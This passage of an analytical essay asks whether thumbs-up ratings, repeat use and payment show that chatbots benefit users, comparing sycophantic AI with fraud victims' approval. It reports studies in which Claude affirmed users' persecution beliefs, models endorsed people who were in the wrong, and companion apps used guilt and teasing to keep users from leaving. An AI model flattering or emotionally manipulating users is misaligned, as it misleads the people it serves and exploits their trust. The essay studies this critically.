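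The investors had some reason to distrust the government, since many Russians had lost their savings after a price reform in 1992. Some investors were not deceived about MMM either. Just before the collapse, several told The Moscow Times (*Investors Play On In MMM 'Pyramid'*) that they knew it was a pyramid and expected to get out in time. Anyone who had sold in June had made money and could sincerely recommend it. After the collapse, one woman in the queue said that the more everyone bought, the better her chance of getting paid back. The queue included believers, gamblers and people trying to rescue their savings, and a count of customers would have treated them all as satisfied.

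Averaging many opinions removes errors only to the extent that people make them independently. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* opinions is as reliable as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten million opinions are worth about five. MMM's investors watched the same announced prices and the same television advertisements, so their errors were probably very far from independent. A model that flatters all its users in the same way could create the same problem for a company that averages their ratings.

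### Which mechanisms need a deliberate deceiver?

Some of these mechanisms depend on somebody who intends to deceive. Invented balances, fake customer support, forged documents, coached answers and the strategic confession all require a person, or a system acting for one, to keep up a false story and prevent the victim from checking it. Romance scammers also stage near wins, but any product that keeps a reward just out of reach could produce those without a lie.

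Attachment requires much less. The victims Whitty studied valued daily contact with someone who remembered what they said, admired them and did not judge them. Judy, who talked to her scammer for two hours a night, said that she lived for his morning email and felt "completely addicted". He used an invented identity, but he did give her hours of real attention. Once a victim is attached, denial, dissonance or reluctance to write off what she has already invested can keep her attached and paying without any outside help.

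An experiment by Gressel and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of attention. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was a language model. Both partners followed a trust-building plan that the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks, but neither invented a crisis or a profitable investment. The volunteers trusted the model more (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the model and four (18%) for the human. One volunteer called the model a very good listener who made him feel "heard and understood".

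The sample was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. The volunteers were also misled into thinking that the model was a person, so the experiment doesn't show that attention would work as well on people who know they are talking to a chatbot.

People can also become isolated without a deceiver causing it. Judy's children were used to seeing her absorbed in the computer every evening, and nobody had to forbid her to talk to them. In Iran, where the law prohibits relationships before marriage, Amirkhani and colleagues' interviewees had strong reasons to hide theirs whether or not a scammer asked them to. Someone who is embarrassed about how much she confides in a chatbot may also keep quiet about it, so nobody who knows her can disagree with the chatbot.

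## Do chatbot users rate harmful conversations highly?

On Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, conversations that could distort users' beliefs or decisions get a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. In experiments, people also think better of a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel, even though it leaves them less willing to apologise. But a potentially harmful conversation may not have caused any harm, and nobody has measured how many users approve of a chatbot that is exploiting them.

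### Searching 1.5 million conversations for risk

The largest body of evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions go against her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what she did afterwards, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation disempowers the user.

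Their example is a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. Reality distortion occurs if a chatbot tells her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Value judgment distortion occurs if it leads her to put economic needs above wildlife when that isn't what she believes. Action distortion occurs if she is short of time, asks it to write her public comment on the project, and submits a text that doesn't reflect her position. This can happen even to someone who has the facts right and knows what she values.

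To protect users' privacy, language models did the reading. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where the risk was negligible, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. If a user gets a statistic wrong and Claude lets it pass, the potential for reality distortion is mild. If Claude tells a user that he is right about the government plot, it is severe. Anthropic published these rates in its own summary of the study:

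| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user routinely leaves moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

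Severe potential of each kind therefore appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, the most common subject.

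Rates this low are hard to measure. On a test set of conversations, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of people's ratings, but that is a loose standard for rare events. If Opus wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, false alarms would make up about two thirds of the reported severe cases of reality distortion. The screening step also missed just over a tenth of the conversations that deserved a closer look.

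Some of the severe cases are hard to explain away, though. In one group of conversations, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over 30 to 50 exchanges. Claude rarely made things up and much more often agreed with a theory the user had proposed, which the user then built on. Models wrote these descriptions too, and the researchers noticed that the descriptions weren't always faithful to the transcripts.

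### Who presses thumbs-up?

Most conversations get no rating, so to study approval the researchers turned to a separate sample. It contained more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which the user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They classified these in the same way and calculated

positivity rate = thumbs-up ÷ (thumbs-up + thumbs-down)

For all three kinds of potential, conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe had a positivity rate above the average for the whole sample. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, so users giving higher ratings to conversations about relationships than to ones about broken code can't be the only reason.

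The rate was also above average when a transcript contained signs that the user had come to believe something false, such as "you've opened my eyes". If Opus classified these transcripts correctly, these users were giving deceived approval. They are the study's closest equivalent to Charlie, who trusted his trading app because the screen showed a profit. The rate was below average when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, which users often regretted.

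The ratings are weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because users choose whether to rate. Pressing thumbs up or thumbs down sends Anthropic the full conversation, which may discourage people who have just discussed something private, such as their marriage. People are also more likely to rate conversations they found unusually good or bad.

This alone could produce a higher positivity rate. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, whether the conversation is ordinary or flagged. After an ordinary conversation, 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 2% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. A thousand users then give eight thumbs-up and four thumbs-down, a positivity rate of 67%. If flagged conversations move people more, so that 2% of satisfied users respond, a thousand users give sixteen thumbs-up and four thumbs-down, and the rate rises to 80% even though users are no more satisfied.

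Thumbs ratings may miss some of the most serious complaints. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) asked people to imagine getting various bad answers and observed how they tried to report them. Participants readily chose the thumbs for an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. But when the answer was potentially harmful, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting.

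The mix of raters also changes over time. In the Claude sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential grew, rising sharply around June 2025, and the researchers couldn't say why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or newer models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complained about them and personal conversations became a larger share of the sample.

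The way the study defines risk may explain part of the link between risk and approval. If a user tells Claude that she trusts only its ethical guidance, Opus counts that towards value judgment distortion, and users who say such things are probably also more likely to give a thumbs-up. The guidelines for action distortion also take the user's behaviour into account. This objection is weakest for reality distortion, which the guidelines define by what Claude says, but the positivity rate was above average there as well.

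A rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user who got forty good answers and one bad one may rate it highly because of the forty. More importantly, nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better answer to the same question. If she would have liked it just as much, her thumbs-up gives a company no reason to prefer the worse answer. Sharma and colleagues conclude only that if users had noticed these patterns and disliked them, the ratings should have shown it. That seems right, and it makes a high rating poor evidence that a conversation was safe.

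### Giving people a flattering answer at random

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomly gave people either an answer that took their side or one that criticised them. The paper includes three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants in the United States.

The researchers first checked how often chatbots take the user's side when they shouldn't. They collected 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had blamed the poster in every case. Eleven leading models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases on average.

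In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a single reply. The sycophantic version of the reply endorsed their conduct, and the other version agreed with the community's verdict, which participants didn't know. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the final experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

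| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rating of the answer | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The effects were all in the same direction but smaller when people discussed a conflict they had lived through, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about it. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whom the AI had supported.

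For an individual, the difference in ratings is modest. The uncertainty around the 0.46-point difference in the live chats implies that ratings varied by roughly 1.4 points from person to person. If so, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the critical one only about 59% of the time. Nobody could detect this difference from a single user's feedback, but a company running an A/B test on a million people almost certainly would, and would probably read it as an improvement.

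The experiments had no neutral version, so the gap in ratings may come more from participants disliking criticism than from their liking flattery. Cheng and colleagues did look at neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. A chatbot that disagreed tactfully might close much of the gap, and a company would want to know that before concluding that honesty drives users away.

It's also unclear how much harm the flattery did. The researchers measured what people intended to do after one conversation, and didn't follow their friendships afterwards. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and some participants had nothing to apologise for. But because participants were randomly assigned, each group should have had about as many of these people. The sycophantic chatbot made its users more confident on average whether or not they deserved to be, so they couldn't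 tell from its support whether they were right.

Participants still often described the chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If a user wanted comfort after a quarrel, she got it, and her high rating may be quite reasonable. Another user who wanted a fair judgment would give the same rating because she didn't realise she had been given comfort instead. Her rating is deceived approval, even if nobody set out to deceive her.

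Intentional manipulation doesn't necessarily lower ratings either. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that users whom a chatbot manipulated into disclosing private information could be at least as satisfied as other users.

### Following advice without lasting gains

Most people seem to take a chatbot's advice seriously, which makes high ratings matter more. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 people in Britain to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The figure was 62% among people with the most severe problems. GPT-4o also gave the control group advice about hobbies, and 60% of that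 group said they had followed it.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, health and well-being into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had talked about hobbies. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice had improved more than those who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better a few weeks later.

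At the follow-up, participants also said whether the advice they had followed had made them feel better, and the two groups gave similar answers. Their answers matched the well-being scores, which also showed that talking through a problem had helped about as much as talking about hobbies. The study therefore doesn't quite show users approving of something useless. It gives some reason to trust users' judgement, at least when they are asked weeks later instead of in the last minute of the chat.

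Every participant talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell from the study whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did. The study also didn't test harmful advice. A filter replaced risky replies before participants saw them, and a review found that only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. The study does show that a chatbot people like can change what they do. Most of them would probably follow its advice even if it were bad.

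A user's opinion of a chatbot also depends on how much they have used it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. For some participants, the model had access to earlier sessions or a profile of them, and for others it had neither. How competent, useful and close the model seemed to participants depended more on repeated contact than on this information. A rating from a regular user may therefore partly measure familiarity.

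During a two-day pilot, the same researchers read the conversations and found that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in them. They rewrote its instructions to prevent this.

### Users who notice flattery, and users who are glad of it

Many people recognize when a chatbot is flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzes 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Some users tested ChatGPT by proposing business ideas they knew were bad, and it approved of them. Others put the same question to a rival chatbot, or asked the question again with a different slant and got a different answer.

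Many users then changed ChatGPT's settings or their own habits. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions to make ChatGPT less agreeable. One user had told it to challenge his faulty reasoning and was happy with the result. Others learned to skip over ChatGPT's compliments, switched to a competitor, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. The fraud victims in the previous section could not have made the fraudster more honest by giving an instruction.

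Noshin and her co-authors estimate that 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 10% expressed positive ones. These figures are rough because they come from matching words against lists. The forum also can't show how many users notice flattery, because the researchers searched for posts with 73 related keywords, and someone who thinks ChatGPT praises his work because the work is good has no reason to use any of them.

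One person on the forum was convinced that his project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it. When he realised that the praise was empty, he lost all motivation and gave up the project. Until then, he had presumably been satisfied with ChatGPT.

A small experiment suggests that users often fail to notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other, and half said they noticed no difference. One participant did worse with the sycophantic chatbot and blamed this on having asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions. Users who blame themselves for poor results have no reason to press thumbs-down. The sessions were short, though, and people may notice flattery more easily with experience or deliberate testing. Reddit users who spotted ChatGPT's flattery had often been using it for months or had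 tested it on purpose.

A chatbot's ratings improve when users who dislike flattery leave. Suppose that 300 of a chatbot's 1,000 users dislike flattery and that 40% of them rate its answers favourably, compared with 90% of the other 700. Overall, 75% of ratings are favourable. If half of the 300 switch to a competitor, that figure rises to 81%, even though the answers have not improved.

Noshin and colleagues also describe users who are glad of the flattery. Many were dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, and said a chatbot's steady reassurance had helped them recognise abuse, get through a mental health crisis or criticise themselves less. Some said it had saved their lives. One commenter, who claimed to work in mental health, defended GPT-4o for telling people in despair that getting this far was already remarkable. When someone objected that ChatGPT had only flattered a woman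 during her divorce, another user replied that this might have been exactly what she needed.

These people know far more about their own lives than a researcher reading their posts does. Their accounts are still expressions of approval, though, and someone with an unhealthy attachment might write much the same. Other users on the forum compared their reliance on ChatGPT's praise to an addiction. But many of the grateful users knew that the chatbot tended to agree with them and valued it anyway, as we would expect if they had thought their approval through.

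Some other evidence doesn't depend on users' gratitude. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared advice from chatbots with the top-voted human replies on Reddit, in two studies with 210 participants. They ranked the chatbots higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth. They also ranked GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The protesters who wanted to keep GPT-4o may therefore have been right about the quality of its advice. However, the experts judged written advice and couldn't see how months of nightly conversation affect a person.

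### How far does the comparison with fraud go?

The comparison with fraud victims works best for people who ask only a chatbot whether they are right. A victim of investment fraud judges the investment by a balance that the fraudster controls. Similarly, a man who asks only Claude whether his colleagues are plotting against him judges his theory by Claude's answers, and if these always agree with him, asking again makes him more certain. In the experiments on quarrels, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they gave users less reason for doubt. One Reddit user worried that ChatGPT encourages people to withdraw from friends who are trying to help them. That would resemble the isolation in romance scams, but the worry is based on one person's impression of what happens to others.

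Chatbot conversations differ greatly from fraud because they often involve no deceiver. A fraudster prepares false evidence for victims who check, whereas a sycophantic chatbot usually does nothing to stop a user from checking. She can paste the conversation into another chatbot or ask the original one to argue the opposite case, which it will normally do. The Reddit users who caught ChatGPT flattering them used checks this simple.

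Users also ask for what they get. Anthropic emphasises that they are "not being passively manipulated", since they ask questions such as "what should I do?" and accept the answer with little resistance. This differs from fraud in which a stranger makes contact on TikTok, but MMM's investors queued up to buy too, so asking doesn't rule out exploitation. People who ask for something want it, but they may be wrong about what it is. A woman who asks Claude to write a difficult message to her sister can read the message before she sends it. If she asks whether she or her sister was in the wrong, she can't tell from the answer whether Claude would have said the same to her sister.

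The most important difference is that the harm in the chatbot studies is mostly potential, whereas the people FBI agents telephoned were all being robbed. In the random sample of Claude conversations, about 0.48% had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and 0.048% contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, or about one for every ten. For action distortion, the figures were roughly 0.9% and 0.018%, or one for every fifty. Sharma and colleagues regard their counts of actual distortion as minimums, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Even so, most of the flagged conversations contain no sign that anything went wrong, and a thumbs-up on one of those may be sound, so it would be a mistake to apply the FBI's 78% to satisfied chatbot users.

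Finally, a fake trading app is worth nothing to the people who trust it, while a chatbot that agrees too readily may still help someone through a bad night. The chatbot could still be exploiting that person, since the hiker in the desert was exploited even though she gained from her bargain. The test is whether an equally warm but more honest chatbot would have done the user more good. The experiments on quarrels come closest to that test, but their honest chatbot was a critic, and each experiment lasted only one conversation.

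## Is returning or paying better evidence than a rating?

Someone who keeps returning to a product or paying for it almost certainly wants it, and a rating is less clear evidence of that. But neither returning nor paying shows that the product does them any good. Four mail-fraud businesses that never delivered what they promised got most of their customers to pay again. In experiments with chatbots, people became more attached to a system while enjoying it less.

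### The case for watching what people do

Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, which they call revealed preference. A rating is free, so people may give one out of politeness or habit. A subscription costs money every month and a long conversation can take up an evening, so someone who keeps spending money or time on a product probably values it. Actions are also harder to fake. A company can buy a thousand five-star reviews cheaply, but it would struggle to fake a thousand subscribers who pay for a year.

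Retention can also be measured for every user, while the thumbs ratings on Claude come only from users who choose to press a button. Surveys depend on self-knowledge as well as willingness to answer. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) compared survey answers with usage records in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, partly because the answers may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do. A return visit also comes later than a thumbs-up, so the user has had time to try the advice. Someone who asked for a raise on a chatbot's advice and was ridiculed by his boss may not come back.

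OpenAI similarly argues that if ChatGPT helps people, they will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". But the company also writes that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Someone who wanted help understanding a lab result doesn't need to return once she understands it, so even by the company's own account, low use can mean either success or failure.

Retention is the strongest evidence that a product helps users when they can tell whether it helped and can easily leave if it didn't. A plumber's repeat customers are good evidence because they know whether the tap still drips and could hire someone else. Without those conditions, returning or paying shows only that a user's approval is sincere. The woman in Singapore who sent S$600,000 to someone posing as Elon Musk sincerely trusted him while he was defrauding her.

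### Customers of a product that delivered nothing

*Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023) analysed the customer databases of four fraudulent businesses. The US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes committed by mail, had seized the databases. Two of the businesses sold the services of supposed psychics, Maria Duval and Maria Rochefort. The other two told people they had won a sweepstake or lottery and had to pay a fee to collect the prize. All four recorded the date and amount of each payment. The records run from 1999 to 2018 and cover 1.38 million Americans, who made 11.9 million payments worth $347 million.

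A manager who saw these payment figures without knowing what the company sold would think that customers loved the product more the longer they used it. Of all customers, 62% paid more than once. Of those who had paid twice, 76% paid a third time, and the share who paid again rose to 81% after the third payment and 84% after the fourth. The average gap between payments fell from 201 days at the start to 20 days after the twentieth payment. *Using Scammers’ Data to Estimate the Impact and Importance of Preventing Repeat* (2024) puts the share who paid more than 20 times at 8.8%. These customers made an average of 59 payments totaling $1,771 and brought in 62% of the revenue.

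The rising percentages don't show that anyone became more loyal. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 customers have a 40% chance of paying again each time and the other 400 have a 95% chance. After the first payment, 620 customers (62%) pay again. Most of the first group have now left, so 74% of the 620 pay a third time, and 83% of those pay a fourth. The percentages rise much as they do in the fraudsters' records, but nobody has changed their mind. They rise because the doubters leave, as happens with a chatbot's ratings.

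The shrinking gaps are ambiguous for a similar reason, since people who reach a twentieth payment tend to pay often. The businesses may also have sent more letters to their best customers. The databases contain no record of ignored letters (National Institute of Justice, *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records*, 2025), so we can't tell whether a frequent payer was unusually willing or just received more letters.

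These records suggest that a repeat payment proves little. Suppose a good mail-order business gets 70% of its customers to order again, and a worthless one gets 62%. Someone who thinks a business is equally likely to be good or worthless, and then learns that a customer ordered again, should raise the chance that it is good from 50% to only 53%. Counting payments instead of people is even less reliable, because fewer than one customer in ten paid more than 20 times, but those customers made about 60% of all the payments.

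A single payment averaged $24 for the sweepstakes and lotteries and $34 for the psychics, and some customers may have thought that a fair price for a few days of hope, which is also why people buy real lottery tickets. But a real ticket has a chance of winning, while the hope these customers bought depended on a lie. Some of them may also not have realised that successive letters came from the same business, which weakens the comparison with an app, whose users know what they are opening. Still, a person who pays dozens of times for prizes that never come has had plenty of chances to find out that the product doesn't work. Denial and near wins, which help to keep romance-scam victims paying, may also have kept these customers paying.

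Age probably mattered too. Among people whose birth dates the psychics had recorded, those in their 80s made up 15% of the victims and suffered 30% of the losses. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024), which uses the same databases, found that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than those in their 50s. The victims who kept paying were therefore disproportionately people who may have found it hardest to judge the offer.

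Langton and colleagues also tested whether a warning would stop people from paying. Postal inspectors had intercepted and returned money sent from 2,253 addresses to suspected fraudsters. Each address was then randomly assigned to receive nothing more, a letter explaining the scam, or the letter followed by several further mailings. Over the next four months, inspectors intercepted new payments from 28.6% of the addresses that got no warning, 26.2% of those that got the letter, and 23.5% of those that got the full series. Only the full series produced a statistically significant reduction.

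The inspectors caught only part of the mail, so the true percentages were higher, and some recipients may never have read the warnings. But even the full series of warnings stopped fewer than one in five of the people who would otherwise have paid again. Similarly, many customers who keep paying a company after bad publicity may have ignored the publicity rather than weighed it and decided that the product is worth it.

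### Wanting something more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a person can want something without liking it, as when a gambler no longer enjoys the machines and still can't stay away. A rating given after a conversation is closer to a measure of liking, and retention to a measure of wanting.

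Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot could separate them. They wanted versions of the same model that differed only in how hard they tried to befriend the user. A language model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a list *v* that pushes the model towards friendliness, and added a multiple of it to the model's own numbers *h* at each step:

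new state = *h* + λ*v*

With λ = 1, the model joked, talked about its feelings and claimed to have had personal experiences, while with λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers made five versions between these extremes from Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a version, a topic (personal matters or politics), and a model that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. The table compares the friendly versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0), in points on scales from 0 to 100.

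| What participants reported | Average effect of a friendly model | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, too small to distinguish from zero | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | The lead shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | The lead grew |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end |

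Participants got used to the friendly models and warmed to the cold ones, but they became sadder about parting from the friendly ones and more interested in having an AI companion later. The friendly models improved people's mood a little right after a conversation, but this faded, and after a month Kirk and colleagues found no effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social contact. For emotional health, they could rule out a difference of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics.

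In this trial, 23% of participants ended up wanting the AI more while liking it less. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down, and random changes alone would put about a quarter of them in each group. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more convincing. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly model instead of a cold one, one more person ended up wanting it more and liking it less. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

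The trial didn't measure retention directly, because participants followed a fixed schedule. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when it was natural to be sad about losing the model. But 44% of participants spent extra time on an optional goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate trial who had talked to the model only once. Ten minutes a day for twenty days is little more than three hours, so it's less surprising that the model didn't help people than that they grew attached to it so quickly.

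A company that switches from ratings to retention may therefore replace one error with another. A one-day test exaggerates how much people will like a friendly model later. A month-long test of who comes back corrects for that, but retention could also rise because users have become attached in the meantime. Attachment and enjoyment both peaked at about λ = 0.5, and the researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was as friendly as their model at λ = 0.28. A company that made its model somewhat friendlier would probably improve both its ratings and its retention.

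### Are the heaviest users worse off?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among the 981 who finished, those who used it longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and compulsive use. This is evidence against treating retention as a measure of benefit.

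But the researchers randomised only the form of the conversation (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and its subject (personal, impersonal or open), not how long people used the chatbot. The clearest experimental result is that people assigned to the expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned to text. For the same amount of use, people assigned to a voice were slightly less lonely than people assigned to text, and people assigned to personal subjects were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. These comparisons aren't purely experimental, because they adjust for time spent, which the assignment had changed.

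The link between heavy use and loneliness has several possible explanations. Talking to ChatGPT may take time away from friends. Lonely people may talk to it more because they have fewer friends to see. Something else, such as a breakup in the second week, may cause both. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps address the second explanation but doesn't account for events during the trial, such as a breakup. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to the slight overall fall in loneliness. Of the 2,539 people the researchers recruited, 1,558 didn't finish, so the results may leave out those who found daily chatting useless or unpleasant.

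Phang and colleagues looked for similar patterns among ordinary users. They ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to find signs such as affection or requests for emotional support. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most rarely or never showed a given sign, and the top tenth accounted for much of the total. A few showed it in more than half their conversations. In a survey with 4,076 replies, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, although most of them didn't. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from these records whether the model changed people or events in people's lives changed how they used it.

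So we can't conclude that ChatGPT made its heaviest users lonely. People who visit a hospital every week are in worse health than people who never go, but the visits may be keeping them alive. Still, a company that measured success by retention would rank the loneliest and most dependent people in this trial near the top, whether the chatbot was helping or harming them.

### Staying because leaving is hard

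A return visit shows only that someone preferred staying to leaving at that moment. A company can encourage return visits by improving the product or by making it more unpleasant to leave.

Some companion apps pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving. Five of the apps used emotional pressure in 37% of their replies, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret, and some described the character physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness app and is run by a public benefit corporation, never used such pressure in 200 attempts.

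The researchers tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. All five kinds of pressure kept people longer than the ordinary farewell.

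After each farewell, people rated their enjoyment, curiosity, guilt and anger. The extra messages were associated with curiosity or anger, depending on the tactic, rather than enjoyment. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint of a secret raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people had replied to the pressure, 75% of them repeated that they wanted to leave. One person told the companion, "Sorry that's a little creepy", a reply that the company's statistics would count as engagement.

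A minute and a half is a short delay, and the participants may have been in less of a hurry than real users because the experiment told them to say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues also showed another 1,137 people one of the farewells and asked whether they would consider quitting the app. Being held back by force raised the intention to quit from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale. With the hint of a secret, which had kept people longest, it was 43. This result is more worrying, because a company that tracked both time spent and cancellations would see people staying much longer and no rise in cancellations.

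Leaving can also be hard because other people stay. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth studied this in *When product markets become collective traps*. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) summarises their argument: people join a social network to avoid exclusion even if joining makes them worse off, and they could escape only by leaving together.

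Suppose an app wastes $5 worth of each student's time a month, but a student who quits alone misses $20 worth of plans a month. Each student is better off staying and would want at least $15 a month to quit alone, but would pay up to $5 a month for the whole class to quit. Retention is 100%, and every student chooses freely and understands the facts, yet they would all be better off if the app didn't exist.

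This trap matters less for chatbots, since few people talk to one because their friends do. It could arise at work, if employees feel they must use a chatbot because their colleagues do. But even without such a trap, how much someone values keeping a product depends on what happens if she gives it up, and that may have little to do with whether starting to use it made her life better.

### What the GPT-4o protests can show

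OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, a few months after rolling back the flattering update, and many users lost a model they hadn't chosen to leave. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the withdrawal within 24 hours after paying customers protested. It permanently retired the model in ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, amid renewed protests.

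The protesters were upset about different things. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) traces the opposition to users' reliance on GPT-4o for work and their emotional attachment to it, and finds that taking away the choice turned private complaints into a protest about rights. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes comments from a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" over a lost friend and an English-speaking user who complained that the new version sometimes contradicted itself. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted posts from the movement by theme. Of the posts the researchers could classify, about 15% were about experiences with GPT-4o, another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether to trust the company, and 10% were about users' rights and how companies should govern AI. A user can be angry that a company removed a product without notice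 even if the product was doing her no good.

The people who relied on GPT-4o at work had a practical complaint about losing it, and the experts who ranked its advice above GPT-5's would have understood some of the other complaints. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) therefore goes too far in suggesting that research on companion apps supports reading the protest as grief over an attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Nor does grief show that a relationship was bad, since people grieve for good friends too. The protest does show that losing the model hurt, but the loss would have hurt both someone whose only confidant had helped her through a divorce and someone whose confidant had talked her out of seeing her sister.

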